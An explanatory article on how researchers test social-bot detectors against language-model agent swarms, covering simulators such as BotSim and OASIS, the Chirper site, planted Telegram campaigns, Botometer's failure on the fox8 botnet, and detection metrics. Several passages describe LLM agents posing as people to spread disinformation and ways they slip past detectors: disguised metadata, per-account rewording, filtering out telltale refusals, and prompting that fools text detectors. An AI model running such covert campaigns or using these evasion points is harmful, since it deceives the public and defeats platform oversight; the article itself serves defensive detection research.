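# Testing social-bot detectors against language-model agent swarms in simulated networks

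## Bots, swarms and the two kinds of detector

A social bot is a social-media account run by software. Many bots are harmless, such as those that relay headlines or answer customers' questions for a company. Others pose as people to sell something, inflate a politician's following or make an opinion look more popular than it is. Since about 2010, computer scientists have written programs, called detectors, to find these bots. Detection has become harder now that language models can write a bot's posts and choose its actions. Researchers therefore test detectors by simulating a social network, or by adding invented bots to a recording of a real one, and counting how many of the bots the detector finds.

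### From scripts to swarms

For most of their history, bots ran on scripts, rules their programmers wrote in advance. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, recount that the earliest ones did little except post, so the volume of their posts made them easy to spot. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University set up a few Twitter accounts that posted gibberish. Thousands of bots followed them because their scripts chose accounts at random. Later scripts imitated people more closely. They filled in profiles with material from the web and posted at the times of day people usually do, and some copied one person's topics and timing.

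A script that pushes one slogan through 500 accounts leaves 500 identical strings, while a language model can easily reword the slogan for each account. In a language-model agent, the model also reads a feed and chooses whether the account posts, passes something on or stays silent. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulates Telegram with agents that read up to twelve recent messages per session and respond with up to five actions. Such accounts already exist outside the laboratory. In Salon, Filippo Menczer of Indiana University describes fox8, a network of over a thousand bots that his group's classifier, Botometer, could not tell from people.

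Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. It maintains persistent identities and memory.
2. It coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content.
3. It adapts in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what people reply.
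4. It operates with minimal human oversight.
5. It can deploy across platforms.

Operators of older campaigns scheduled the same message many times so that the platform's ranking system would promote it, but the repetition also exposed them. Language-model swarms can vary their wording, which removes much of that evidence, and adapt in real time, so a pattern that held last month may no longer hold.

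Test campaigns can fall well short of this definition. The ones that Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted reword the message for each channel, but they publish on a fixed schedule and do not respond to whether anyone is listening. The first two properties matter most for detection: the language-model agents have lasting identities, and they pursue a shared goal as a group while varying what they say. These two properties are enough to defeat a search for copied text.

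### Two kinds of detector

An account classifier examines one account at a time and either gives it a bot score or labels it as bot or human. Its designers first turn the account into a row of numbers, which Ferrara and colleagues sort into six classes: how information spreads around the account, its metadata (language, location, creation date), statistics on its contacts, the timing of its posts, the grammar of its text and the emotion in it. A learning algorithm then uses many such rows, each labeled as bot or human, to find the combinations of numbers that best separate the two. Cresci (2020) points out in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* that this approach assumes every bot differs from legitimate accounts in ways its own record shows.

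A coordination detector takes in the activity of a whole collection of accounts and puts out groups whose members behave more alike than chance or shared interest explains. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure:

- The analyst picks a behavioural trace that independent people would seldom share, such as the same images or the same sequence of hashtags.
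- The program links every account to the traces it left.
- It then links accounts to each other, with a weight for how far their traces overlap. One common weight, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of traces two accounts share by the number that either of them left. If one account posted ten different images and another eight, with six in common, the weight is 6/12, or 0.5.
- After dropping the weak links, it reads off the clusters that remain.

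The method doesn't need any bots to be labelled beforehand. It can also detect behaviour that looks innocent in any one account. For example, it is unremarkable for one user to change handle, but when a group of accounts rotates the same handles among its members, that is hard to explain as coincidence.

Accounts in a cluster may be coordinated without being automated or deceptive. Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and human-run accounts working together in the same campaigns. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a 2024 survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, traces much of the research to 2018, when Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. But protest movements and boycotts also coordinate, and they do so openly. Even when working as designed,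 a coordination detector may therefore flag a well-organised group of activists, and an account classifier may classify a convincing bot as human. Cresci adds that small groups of loosely coordinated bots may leave too little evidence for any group method to detect them.

The two kinds of detector can produce similar-looking outputs. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measure the similarity of every pair of channels, then score each channel by adding up its five strongest ties. Researchers can evaluate this score as they would a classifier's, but it depends entirely on what the other channels did.

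### Why real platforms offer so little ground truth

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires ground truth, which means knowing for certain which accounts are bots or campaign members. Almost nobody except the people who run a campaign knows this, so researchers usually rely on human judgement, which has become less reliable. In an experiment that Cresci reports, hundreds of tech-savvy social-media users recognised older bots 91% of the time but newer ones only 24%.

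Dataset builders have tried to get around this with more annotators and more checks. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) describes a dataset for which 315 people each judged 1,000 accounts, plus 20 check accounts mixed in. The annotators whom the researchers kept as reliable got 93.75% of the check accounts right on average, but their agreement with each other was only 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The check accounts may have been easier to judge than the rest. *TwiBot-20* (2021), a Twitter benchmark, used five annotators per account and still calls the crowdsourced results unreliable on their own. For the much larger *TwiBot-22* (2022), experts labelled 1,000 accounts, and the remaining labels were produced with the help of eight hand-written rules and seven existing bot detectors. A new detector's score on that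 benchmark therefore partly reflects how well it agrees with older detectors.

The near-perfect scores in the bot-detection literature largely reflected how researchers had collected and labeled their accounts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found that on one of the most popular Twitter datasets, a single yes/no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy, close to that of the best neural network. One question worked because the human accounts had come from a project on natural disasters. Detectors trained on one dataset did badly on others.

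Platforms know more than outsiders, but they keep their removal systems secret, as Hays and colleagues note. Some publish takedown lists, which contain only what they caught. They may miss a lot, since Cresci cites a finding that platforms removed 60% of older bots and 5% of newer ones. If a researcher grades a detector against such a list, finding a campaign that the platform missed counts as a false alarm.

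Meanwhile, researchers have lost access to much of the raw data. X withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The access that X still offered researchers under European law was equivalent to a commercial tier costing $5,000 or more a month, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The European Commission found that X accepted 4.7% of researchers' requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). It fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly over this.

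Researchers may regain some of that access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access, and X has six months to carry it out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, expects that only new applications will show whether the plan works. Even generous access would give researchers posts without showing who or what wrote them.

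The main case for simulation is that researchers who create the bots know which accounts they are. Schroeder and colleagues go further and argue that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave, because defenders cannot inspect the decision-making inside a hostile one. Cresci had reached a similar conclusion six years earlier for a different reason. Detectors have always reacted to bots that someone had already noticed, and inventing bots lets researchers look for weaknesses before an attacker does.

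Researchers who plant a campaign in recorded data know which accounts are theirs, but they can't be sure the others are organic, because some may belong to a real campaign that nobody has found. A wholly simulated network removes that doubt, but its simulated bystanders may not behave like people.

### How to read a detector's score

Four common measures apply once a detector has flagged some accounts and passed the rest:

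- **Accuracy** is the share of all accounts that it labels correctly.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots.
- **Recall** is the share of bots that it flags.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays low if either of them is low.

Many detectors rank accounts from most to least suspicious, and three further measures score that ranking. Suppose a detector ranks ten accounts, three of which are bots, and places the bots first, third and sixth.

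- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random bot ranks above a random organic account; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three bots and seven humans make 21 pairs, and the bot ranks higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.81.
- **Average precision** takes the precision at each place where a bot appears and averages the results. Here that is the mean of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, or 0.72.
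- **Precision among the top K** is the share of bots in the first K places. For K = 3 it is 2/3. An analyst with time to check only K accounts cares about this number most.

Several of these measures depend heavily on how common bots are. Take a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans, and run it on a million accounts:

| | Half the accounts are bots | 1% of the accounts are bots |
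|---|---|---|
| Bots caught | 450,000 of 500,000 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Humans wrongly flagged | 25,000 of 500,000 | 49,500 of 990,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When bots are rare, about 85 of every 100 accounts it flags belong to people, because humans far outnumber bots. Its accuracy is still higher than when bots are more common, and would rise further, to 99%, if it flagged no accounts.

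If b is the share of bots, r the recall and f the share of humans wrongly flagged, precision equals br / (br + (1 − b)f). AUC does not depend on b, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. It can therefore be high even when few of the top-ranked accounts are bots. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found this problem with a quiet campaign of ten channels planted among as many as 195 real ones. Their best detector reached an AUC of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.32, and about one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

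Nobody knows the right b for a real platform. Cresci cites an estimate that 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots in 2017, while Hays and colleagues mention Twitter's own claim that bots made up under 5% of the users it could earn money from. The detector in the table would have a precision of about 76% if b were 15% and 49% if it were 5%. Accounts from a single campaign are far rarer than bots in general, since a few hundred accounts on a platform of millions are well below 1%. Training data can have a quite different share of bots. The first publicly available bot detector for Twitter, released in 2014, learned from 15,000 bots and 15,000 humans. To keep 95% precision when only 1% of accounts are bots, the detector in the table would have to flag only about one human in 2,000 instead of one in 20.

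## How a simulated network with known bots is built

The four designs below differ in where their organic accounts come from and whether those accounts can react to bots. These two choices largely determine which signals a detector can use.

### Agents added to recorded human activity

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) placed language-model agents in a saved copy of Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits. The real users' posts and comments stay unchanged, and the agents read them and comment on them as if the conversation were still going on.

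The recording is the core of what Qiao and colleagues call the social environment, a store of accounts, messages, times and replies. The program adds whatever the agents write to this store. Two filters choose what an agent reads. The first selects messages that fit the agent's current date, and the second ranks them by popularity and freshness, roughly as Reddit ranks its pages. A perception step then writes the selection out as text for the model, listing each post with its author, time and number of likes, followed by its comments and their replies.

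BotSim has seven actions: create a user, post, comment, repost, like, keep browsing, and end. The Reddit version needs only posting, commenting and browsing once the accounts exist. To carry out an action, a "decision centre" gives the model four more things besides the feed:

- a goal, which the operator sets, such as spreading claims about a particular event between two dates;
- a role, meaning a name, age, gender, education, location and set of interests;
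- background knowledge, in the form of news reports, because the model may not know about recent events;
- a memory of what the agent itself has already posted on the subject.

A run then goes as follows.

1. The model breaks the operator's goal into a list of dated actions for each agent.
2. The program takes the next action on the list, moves the agent to that date and gathers the feed, the memory and the background reports.
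3. The model fills in the details: which post to answer, what to write and at what time.
4. If nothing in the feed is on topic, the agent browses further. If the feed is empty, it drops the action.
5. The program adds the new post or comment to the environment, where other agents can find it, and returns to step 2.

A BotSim agent posts according to a preset plan instead of deciding from its feed when to post. The language model chooses only what to say and whom to answer, so a detector that relies on the timing of these accounts' activity is mostly measuring the planner. The published pseudocode also completes one agent's whole plan before starting the next agent's. Taken literally, this means that later agents can answer earlier ones but earlier agents can never answer later ones, which is a poor imitation of accounts working together.

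### What BotSim-24 contains

With this program Qiao and colleagues made BotSim-24, a dataset that covers six news subreddits from June 2023 to June 2024. It has 1,907 real Reddit users and 1,000 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents' goal is to spread disinformation. Of the 1,000, 250 concentrate on the war in Ukraine, 201 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and 549 on American politics. They also join in ordinary discussion of world news as cover.

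The bot labels are certain, but the human labels are less reliable. Five active Reddit users judged each recorded account, and the researchers kept it only if more than 80% of them, meaning all five, called it human. People are bad at recognising newer bots, so a few of the 1,907 accounts may still be bots. The rule also excludes real people who look slightly automated, whom a detector would be most likely to flag by mistake.

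The researchers disguised the agents' metadata, text and interactions. To make the metadata realistic, they had the model plan each agent's activity from statistics on the real users. The model also wrote each comment to suit the thread and the agent's role, and chose whom to reply to. Older bots often posted things that didn't fit the conversation and followed a fixed rule for replies. The published totals show how closely the agents' metadata matched the humans' on average. The agents wrote 18.3 posts each and the humans 18.0. The agents commented on posts somewhat more often (29.5 times against 23.4) and replied to other people's comments a little less (1.4 against 1.8).

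Qiao and colleagues also removed evidence that a platform's own staff would have. They left out each account's joining date and its karma, Reddit's tally of the votes a user has received, because BotSim can't generate either realistically. They deleted links, formatting and images from the human text because the model's text had none. The remaining metadata consists of ten numbers, such as the length of the username and the ratio of posts to comments.

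One difference survived the disguise. Subtracting the human accounts from all accounts in each subreddit gives the following:

| Subreddit | Human accounts | Bot accounts | Share that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| worldnews | 985 | 420 | 30% |
| politics | 1,185 | 559 | 32% |
| news | 872 | 599 | 41% |
| InternationalNews | 275 | 279 | 50% |
| UpliftingNews | 173 | 93 | 35% |
| GlobalTalk | 15 | 327 | 96% |

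If these counts are right, a detector could find about a third of the bots by checking whether an account is active in GlobalTalk, and it would wrongly flag only 15 people. Hays and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in older Twitter datasets. The ten metadata numbers don't reveal it, because they include how many subreddits an account uses but not which ones. But Qiao and colleagues suggest that future detectors use community information, and anyone who follows that suggestion should check for this shortcut first.

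The dataset has no follow relationships. Its network consists of comments, and it distinguishes three kinds of link:

- from someone who comments on a post to the post's author (39,594 links);
- from someone who replies to a comment to the author of the post above it (2,577);
- from someone who replies to a comment to the author of that comment (4,347).

Detectors can also use the number of comments between two accounts as the weight of the link.

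Of the 2,907 accounts in BotSim-24, 1,907 are human, so a rule that calls every account human has an accuracy of 65.6% but catches no bots. That figure is the baseline for judging any detector's accuracy on the dataset. A rule that calls every account a bot has an accuracy of 34.4% but an F1 of 0.51, because its recall is perfect. The eleven detectors that Qiao and colleagues tried had accuracies from 50.8% to 89.9%, so the worst was less accurate than calling every account human.

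### Recorded people cannot answer a bot

The real users in BotSim-24 wrote their comments before the agents existed, so no link in the dataset runs from a human to a bot. Agents can reply to people or to other agents, and people reply to each other. Any account that has received a comment from a known human must therefore be human. A detector that uses the network can learn this pattern without learning anything about how language models behave, and Qiao and colleagues give the missing links as one reason why network detectors did well on their data.

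How unrealistic it is for humans never to link to bots depends on the platform and the bots. In samples matched to BotSim-24's numbers of humans and bots, drawn from three Twitter datasets, links from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the total. So a network can have no such links, but an operator who wants to persuade people has failed if nobody responds.

The bots also can't adapt to people's replies, as Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm requires, because the people in the simulation never reply to them. Qiao and colleagues propose either having experts play the part of real users or recruiting a large number of people to use a closed network alongside the bots. Either would cost far more than replaying a recording, and the cost of running the models had already kept BotSim-24 small.

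### A network made up entirely of agents

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator of X and Reddit, replaces the humans with more agents, so every account can read and answer every other. The agents can take 21 actions, including following, muting, searching, liking, commenting and doing nothing. Because agents follow and unfollow each other, the network changes as the simulation runs.

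Each agent carries 24 numbers, one for each hour of the day, which give its chance of being active in that hour. Time moves in steps of three minutes. At every step the program activates some agents according to these chances and shows each of them a selection of posts. The model picks an action and gives a reason for it, and a database stores the result. For X, the selection mixes popular posts from accounts the agent follows with posts from strangers that match its interests. For Reddit, the simulator ranks posts by the site's published "hot" score,

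h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000,

where u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a well-liked post needs ten times the net votes to keep level with one that went up 12.5 hours later.

The largest OASIS run had 196 core agents, which the researchers based on real X users with many followers, and a million ordinary agents with invented profiles. It took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors. The run lasted only 60 steps, and an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so about 55% of the million (0.99 to the power of 60) would never have been active. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that not every action in OASIS involves a call to a language model. A million agents are useful for studying how a rumour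 spreads, but a thousand busy agents would be better for an account classifier, which needs accounts with a history.

OASIS provides a detector with text, follows, likes and a complete log of what each account did. It has no human accounts, although some agents start with a real user's profile, contacts and past posts. If every account is a bot, a researcher can measure recall but can't count false alarms, and a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score. For *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran OASIS with 1,000 agents for 50 rounds, then added 1,000 human accounts before testing detectors. These humans had never interacted with the agents, so any difference between the two sources, from the subjects they discuss to the shape of their networks, can look like a sign of automation.

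Another option is to stay inside the simulator and designate some agents as a campaign and the rest as bystanders. The detector then has to tell the two groups apart even though a language model writes for both. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) points out that standard *OASIS* gives agents no means of coordinating, which makes it poorly suited to this, and adds shared channels and a group memory so that malicious agents can work together. The bystanders are imperfect too, since Yang and colleagues found some clear differences between their agents and people. When a comment started with one dislike, people tended to compensate with likes, whereas the agents added more dislikes. Simulated rumours reached about as many accounts as the real ones had, but through shorter chains.

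### A platform that hosts only bots

Researchers can also collect bot accounts that someone else runs publicly. On Chirper, a site modelled on Twitter that opened in April 2023, every account is a language-model agent. The person who creates an account can only write a description of its character. At each turn, the site prompts the model to choose an action from a menu: post, reply, like, follow, search the web, or look at what is trending.

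The site offers a large volume of posts by language-model agents. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, gathered full histories for about 32,200 accounts in the site's first three months. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, used 7 million English posts from roughly its first year. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports about 70,000 agents and over 140 million posts in all languages over about the same period, and notes that the site ran the agents on several models. No detection researcher designed these accounts, so nobody tuned them to evade a particular detector or to be caught by one.

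Like OASIS, Chirper has no human accounts, so Li and colleagues added some from TwiBot-20. No Chirper account is linked to any of these human accounts, so the researchers left out network detectors and tested only classifiers that use profiles and posts. They also couldn't study timing, because the site stopped displaying exact times partway through the collection.

Chirper's agents are also detached from events in the outside world. When the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in June 2023, daily posts about Russia rose from about half a million to nearly 3.5 million on Twitter but stayed at around 110 on Chirper. Hashemi and Macy found that the agents' favourite subjects included artificial intelligence and its relations with humans, under hashtags such as #AIRights. A classifier trained to tell Chirper from Twitter may therefore have learned only to recognise accounts that talk about being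 an AI, which a bot posing as a person would avoid doing.

The site has no coordinated campaign to find, but it might make a difficult background for testing coordination detectors. Hashemi and Macy report that the similarity between connected accounts' posts grew about sixfold over a year of contact. Nobody had told these accounts to work together, but a method that looks for unusually similar accounts could easily mistake them for a coordinated group.

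### Campaigns planted in real message streams

To test coordination detectors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to recorded messages from public Telegram channels on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each invented channel borrows the title, description and style of a real one. A language model writes ten ordinary posts a day for each channel in response to that day's real headlines. In a loud campaign, each channel adds four posts a day that push the campaign's message, or about 29% of its posts. In a quiet campaign, it adds one, or 9%. The messages concern made-up organisations and events, so the test doesn't produce disinformation about anyone real.

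Planting makes it possible to change one thing at a time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built 20 versions of the campaign, which differ in

- wording: identical text, a fresh paraphrase for each channel, a mixture of English and Russian, or the claim in each channel's own voice;
- timing: all channels within five minutes, or spread over six hours;
- size, and whether the posts carry a link;
- surroundings: a calm fortnight in July 2025, or the first two weeks of the war between Iran and Israel that June.

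The copied and paraphrased versions have the same channels and background, so if a detector finds only the copied one, the wording is the reason. Researchers can seldom make this comparison with a real takedown list.

The detector reads the public posts of every channel, real and invented, and the channels it wrongly flags are real ones with real habits, unlike those in OASIS or Chirper. But Telegram channels often forward each other's posts, and the recorded channels can't forward a campaign they never saw. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore also ran campaigns in a simulated Telegram, where other channels can repeat the message, although a language model also writes most of the background posts there.

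## Classifiers that read profiles and text, including Botometer

Botometer is a Twitter account classifier developed at Indiana University. Its first version, BotOrNot, came out in 2014. By 2022 it was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for social scientists. Many of its users wanted to remove bots from their data before studying what people said.

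### How Botometer scores an account

When it worked on live data, Botometer scored an account in four steps:

1. It downloaded the account's 200 most recent tweets and other people's tweets that mentioned it.
2. It turned these and the profile into more than 1,000 numbers, called features, which cover the six classes that Ferrara and colleagues list. Some are as simple as the length of the username or the number of adjectives in the account's tweets.
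3. It passed the features to a random forest, a large collection of rules learned from accounts that were already labelled as bot or human. Each rule looks at a few features and votes on which group the account resembles more.
4. It converted the votes into a score from 0 (human) to 1 (bot), which the website displayed on a scale from 0 to 5.

Version 4, from 2020, replaced the single forest with several, because humans tend to behave alike while bots come in distinct types. One forest specialises in humans and each of the others in one type of bot. The program combines their results into the overall score and also reports how closely the account resembles each type. CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the announcement by the university's network-science centre, lists six of these sub-scores:

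- astroturf, meaning political bots and accounts that join mass-following schemes and systematically delete their posts;
- fake followers, which people buy to raise their follower counts;
- financial bots, which post about shares and cryptocurrencies;
- self-declared bots, from a public directory;
- spammers;
- other bots.

None of the six covers accounts run by a language model. The training data came from 14 datasets with a total of 37,575 bots and 26,442 humans. Nearly half of the bots (17,882) belong to one collection of spam accounts.

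Botometer's developers tested version 4 by five-fold cross-validation on labelled accounts and obtained an AUC of 0.99. But the test accounts came from the same 14 datasets as the training accounts, so this score measures performance on familiar kinds of bot. Yang and colleagues warn in the tutorial that accuracy may drop on accounts that behave in new ways, write in languages other than English or post very little. They consider this unavoidable for any detector that learns from labelled examples, so they kept retraining the tool.

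Users often misread the score as a probability. An account with 0.7 is more bot-like than one with 0.3, but it doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being a bot. Botometer gives a separate probability that also accounts for how common bots are on Twitter. If that probability is 90% for an account that scored 0.96, then 90% of accounts scoring 0.96 or higher are bots, which is the precision at that threshold. The tutorial calls the other 10% a false positive rate, but the false positive rate is the share of all humans that the detector flags. The conversion assumes Twitter's share of bots, so it would be wrong in a simulated network where a third of the accounts are bots.

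A lighter model, BotometerLite, uses only the profile information that Twitter attached to every tweet. It could check about 8.6 million accounts a day, compared with 43,200 for the full version, and could score accounts from archived tweets. Its developers tried training it on every combination of eight datasets and kept only five, because some contradicted each other.

### Botometer today

The full version needed fresh data from Twitter, and researchers lost free access to that data in 2023. That February, the company promised to keep access free for some useful bots but made no such promise to researchers, Michigan Public (2023) reported. According to *Botometer X Python API*, the software notes from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), the remaining tool, Botometer X, only looks up BotometerLite scores that the observatory calculated from data collected before June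 2023. The university's undated catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, adds that users can also calculate new scores from data they provide.

A simulated account has no archived score. Researchers could perhaps submit its data for a new one, but they would first have to give it a Twitter profile with all the fields the model requires. The agents in BotSim-24 have Reddit profiles with only a few numbers each.

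The controlled tests on Chirper and BotSim-24 used related detectors instead of Botometer. The closest is a random forest that Qiao and colleagues tested on BotSim-24, citing the paper that introduced BotometerLite. They trained it on BotSim-24 itself, using ten numerical features from Reddit, so we can't infer from its accuracy how Botometer would have performed.

### fox8: Botometer against real language-model bots

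The best evidence on Botometer itself comes from real accounts. ChatGPT often refuses forbidden requests with a stock sentence containing the words "as an AI language model", and a bot whose operator doesn't check its output may post the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand, and 76 were probably people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites. By searching for those links, the researchers identified a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites.

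Each account looked ordinary on its own. The accounts had 74 followers and 150 tweets on average, and most were over seven years old. About a quarter of their posts were original tweets, and the rest were replies and reposts. Many occasionally posted selfies stolen from other sites.

Yang and Menczer counted an account as detected if Botometer scored it above 2.5 out of 5. Recall was close to zero for the overall score and for all the sub-scores. Botometer had been trained on accounts collected before ChatGPT existed. Yang and Menczer didn't retrain it on some of the fox8 accounts to see whether it could find the rest, so we can't tell from this result whether Botometer's thousand features contain enough information to identify them.

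Finding accounts by searching for a telltale phrase biases the sample. The search found 9,112 accounts, 1,140 in fox8 and 7,972 others, so every fox8 account had posted the phrase at least once. If the operators had used a keyword filter to block such posts, the study would have missed the whole network. The search also misses bots running on models that refuse in other words or don't refuse at all. Operators who avoid these slips are probably more careful in general, so their bots may well be harder to detect than fox8.

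The sample also overstates how often the bots tried to write something harmful. Of 1,205 tweets in which they gave themselves away, 81% were refusals to produce harmful content. Harmless requests seldom trigger a refusal, so they seldom appear in such a collection. Botometer's recall was zero on the 1,140 accounts, but these probably all belong to one operator, and Botometer might have done better against another operator's network.

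### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text might identify an account whose posts are written by a language model, even when its profile looks human. Yang and Menczer tried two such detectors, OpenAI's AI text classifier and GPTZero, a commercial product.

GPTZero put the probability of machine authorship near zero for everything, including the tweets that stated outright that an AI had written them. OpenAI's classifier also gave most accounts a score near zero when the researchers joined all of an account's tweets into one long text. It did better on single tweets, giving the self-revealing ones very high scores and the others scores across the full range from 0 to 100. Some of the low scores may be correct, since Yang and Menczer can't guarantee that ChatGPT wrote every tweet. They could confidently attribute only the self-revealing tweets to it, and those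 are stock refusals, which are about the easiest machine-written text to recognise.

Averaging the scores of an account's tweets looked more promising. For this test the researchers added 1,140 human accounts from older datasets. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6, and a cut-off of 52.7 gave an F1 of 0.84.

The cut-off behind that F1 produces many false alarms. The humans' averages varied much more than the bots' (a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6). If both groups roughly follow a bell curve, the cut-off catches about 97% of the bots and flags about 34% of the humans. These rates give an F1 of 0.84 when half the accounts are bots, which matches the published result. If 1% of accounts were bots, about 3% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

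Yang and Menczer then tried the method on randomly chosen Twitter accounts. Of the 1,986 that had at least one usable English tweet, it flagged 815, or 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored "thank you" and "amen" above 60. Longer histories helped a little. Accounts with at least four usable tweets scored about the same as the human accounts in the earlier test, but a third of those human accounts had also scored above the cut-off.

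Later detectors use such scores as one clue among several. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines them with profile and behaviour data, and acknowledges that text detectors make mistakes and that suitable prompting can fool them.

### Chirper: a small drop that is hard to interpret

Chirper's accounts are known to be agents, so researchers did not have to identify them by their mistakes. Li and colleagues tested how well two classifiers that rely on profiles and individual posts separated TwiBot-20's human accounts from its older bots, and then from Chirper's agents. One classifier's F1 fell from 0.757 with the older bots to 0.708 with Chirper's agents, and the other's fell from 0.855 to 0.827.

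These losses are far smaller than Botometer's on fox8. But Li and colleagues don't report whether they retrained the classifiers on Chirper accounts. If they didn't, what the classifiers had learned from older bots carried over well to language-model agents. If they did, the scores are surprisingly low, because a classifier should easily learn to recognise agents that often talk about being an AI. Li and colleagues also don't report how many bots and humans the test contained, which affects F1.

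Their measurements of the posts are more informative. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of posts by the same account:

similarity of an account = mean over all pairs i ≠ j of (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of post i, and a score of 1 means that all the posts have the same meaning. Chirper's agents averaged 0.453, so they repeated themselves more than human accounts, which averaged 0.321. Older bots averaged 0.305, about the same as humans.

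The cause seems to be each agent's character description. Li and colleagues extracted five keywords from each post and checked whether any of them also appeared among the keywords of the account's profile. At least one did in 58% of the agents' posts, 33% of the older bots' and 10% of the humans'. For example, an agent described as a vegan chef from Lisbon may keep posting about food and Portugal, whereas a real chef might also post about unrelated things, such as a train journey.

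Staying on topic is a usable sign of automation in an account's text, but it is only visible across several posts. It may be a weaker sign in bots that are trying to hide, because their operators could make them wander off topic, which the people who set up Chirper's agents had no reason to do.

### BotSim-24: what ten numbers and the text reveal

BotSim-24 shows more clearly what a classifier can learn, because Qiao and colleagues trained their detectors on part of the dataset and tested them on held-out accounts. The language models used as judges were not trained on it and saw at most five examples. The table compares each accuracy with the 65.6% that a detector would get by calling every account human.

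| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy | Difference from 65.6% (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | metadata | 77.5% | +11.9 | 0.748 |
| Random forest | metadata | 75.7% | +10.1 | 0.724 |
| Support vector machine | metadata | 74.4% | +8.8 | 0.698 |
| Decision tree | metadata | 71.4% | +5.8 | 0.685 |
| RoBERTa with a neural network | text and metadata | 67.6% | +2.0 | 0.305 |
| Recurrent neural network | text | 50.8% | −14.8 | 0.504 |
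| GPT-4-turbo, five examples | text | 70.8% | +5.2 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3-8B, five examples | text | 57.8% | −7.8 | 0.529 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, five examples | text | 53.6% | −12.0 | 0.579 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, five examples | text | 47.8% | −17.8 | 0.542 |

The four metadata classifiers are standard learning algorithms that use ten numeric features per account. All of them beat the baseline, so the metadata disguise left some differences between agents and humans. Qiao and colleagues don't report which features distinguished the agents, but one may have been the number of subreddits in which an account was active. Their account totals show that agents were active in 2.3 of the six subreddits on average and humans in 1.8.

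The same algorithms do much better on older bots. On TwiBot-20, AdaBoost reached 85.7%, 30 points above the roughly 56% from always choosing the larger class, compared with a lead of 12 points on BotSim-24. Good disguise and the choice of data probably each explain part of the gap. A Twitter profile includes an account's age and number of followers, while BotSim-24 lacks the joining date and karma score. An operator would need time and popular posts to make the date and score look normal, so metadata may be more useful to Reddit's own staff than these results suggest.

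### Poor results on text don't mean that the text is clean

Qiao and colleagues conclude that the agents are nearly impossible to tell from people by their text. Their main evidence is the 50.8% score of the recurrent neural network, a classifier that reads an account's words in order. They compare that score to random guessing.

But a score 15 points below the baseline is weak support for such a strong claim. It suggests that the network learned patterns that didn't hold for new accounts, which happens easily with only about 2,000 training accounts.

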